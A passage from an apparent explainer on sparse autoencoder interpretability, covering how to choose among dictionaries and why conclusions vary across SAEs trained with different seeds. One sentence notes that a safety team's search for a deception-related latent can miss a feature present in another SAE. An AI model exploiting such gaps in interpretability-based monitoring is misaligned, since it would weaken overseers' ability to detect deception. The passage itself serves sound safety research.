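D measures how far apart the two answers are. If two dictionaries have the same low error, the paper recommends reporting both, or what they have in common, rather than picking one arbitrarily. If their predictions differ for an experiment that nobody has run, running it can show which dictionary is better. When some explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can reduce but never increase the number of explanations that do, which is a reason to test several kinds of edit on several kinds of text.

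Someone who believes the network implements one true algorithm needs both accurate predictions and evidence that rules out the alternatives. An engineer who only wants to control the model can accept several dictionaries, but still needs random controls to know whether the SAE is contributing anything.

Some conclusions depend less than others on which dictionary the researcher uses. "Changing this two-dimensional part of the activation changes the hue" is true for any of the hue SAEs, but "the model has a feature for this particular hue" may not be. Claims that something is absent are the least secure. If a safety team searches one SAE for a latent related to deception and finds none, an SAE trained with another seed might still have one. In EleutherAI's experiment, 35 percent of the first SAE's latents had no close match in either of the other two.
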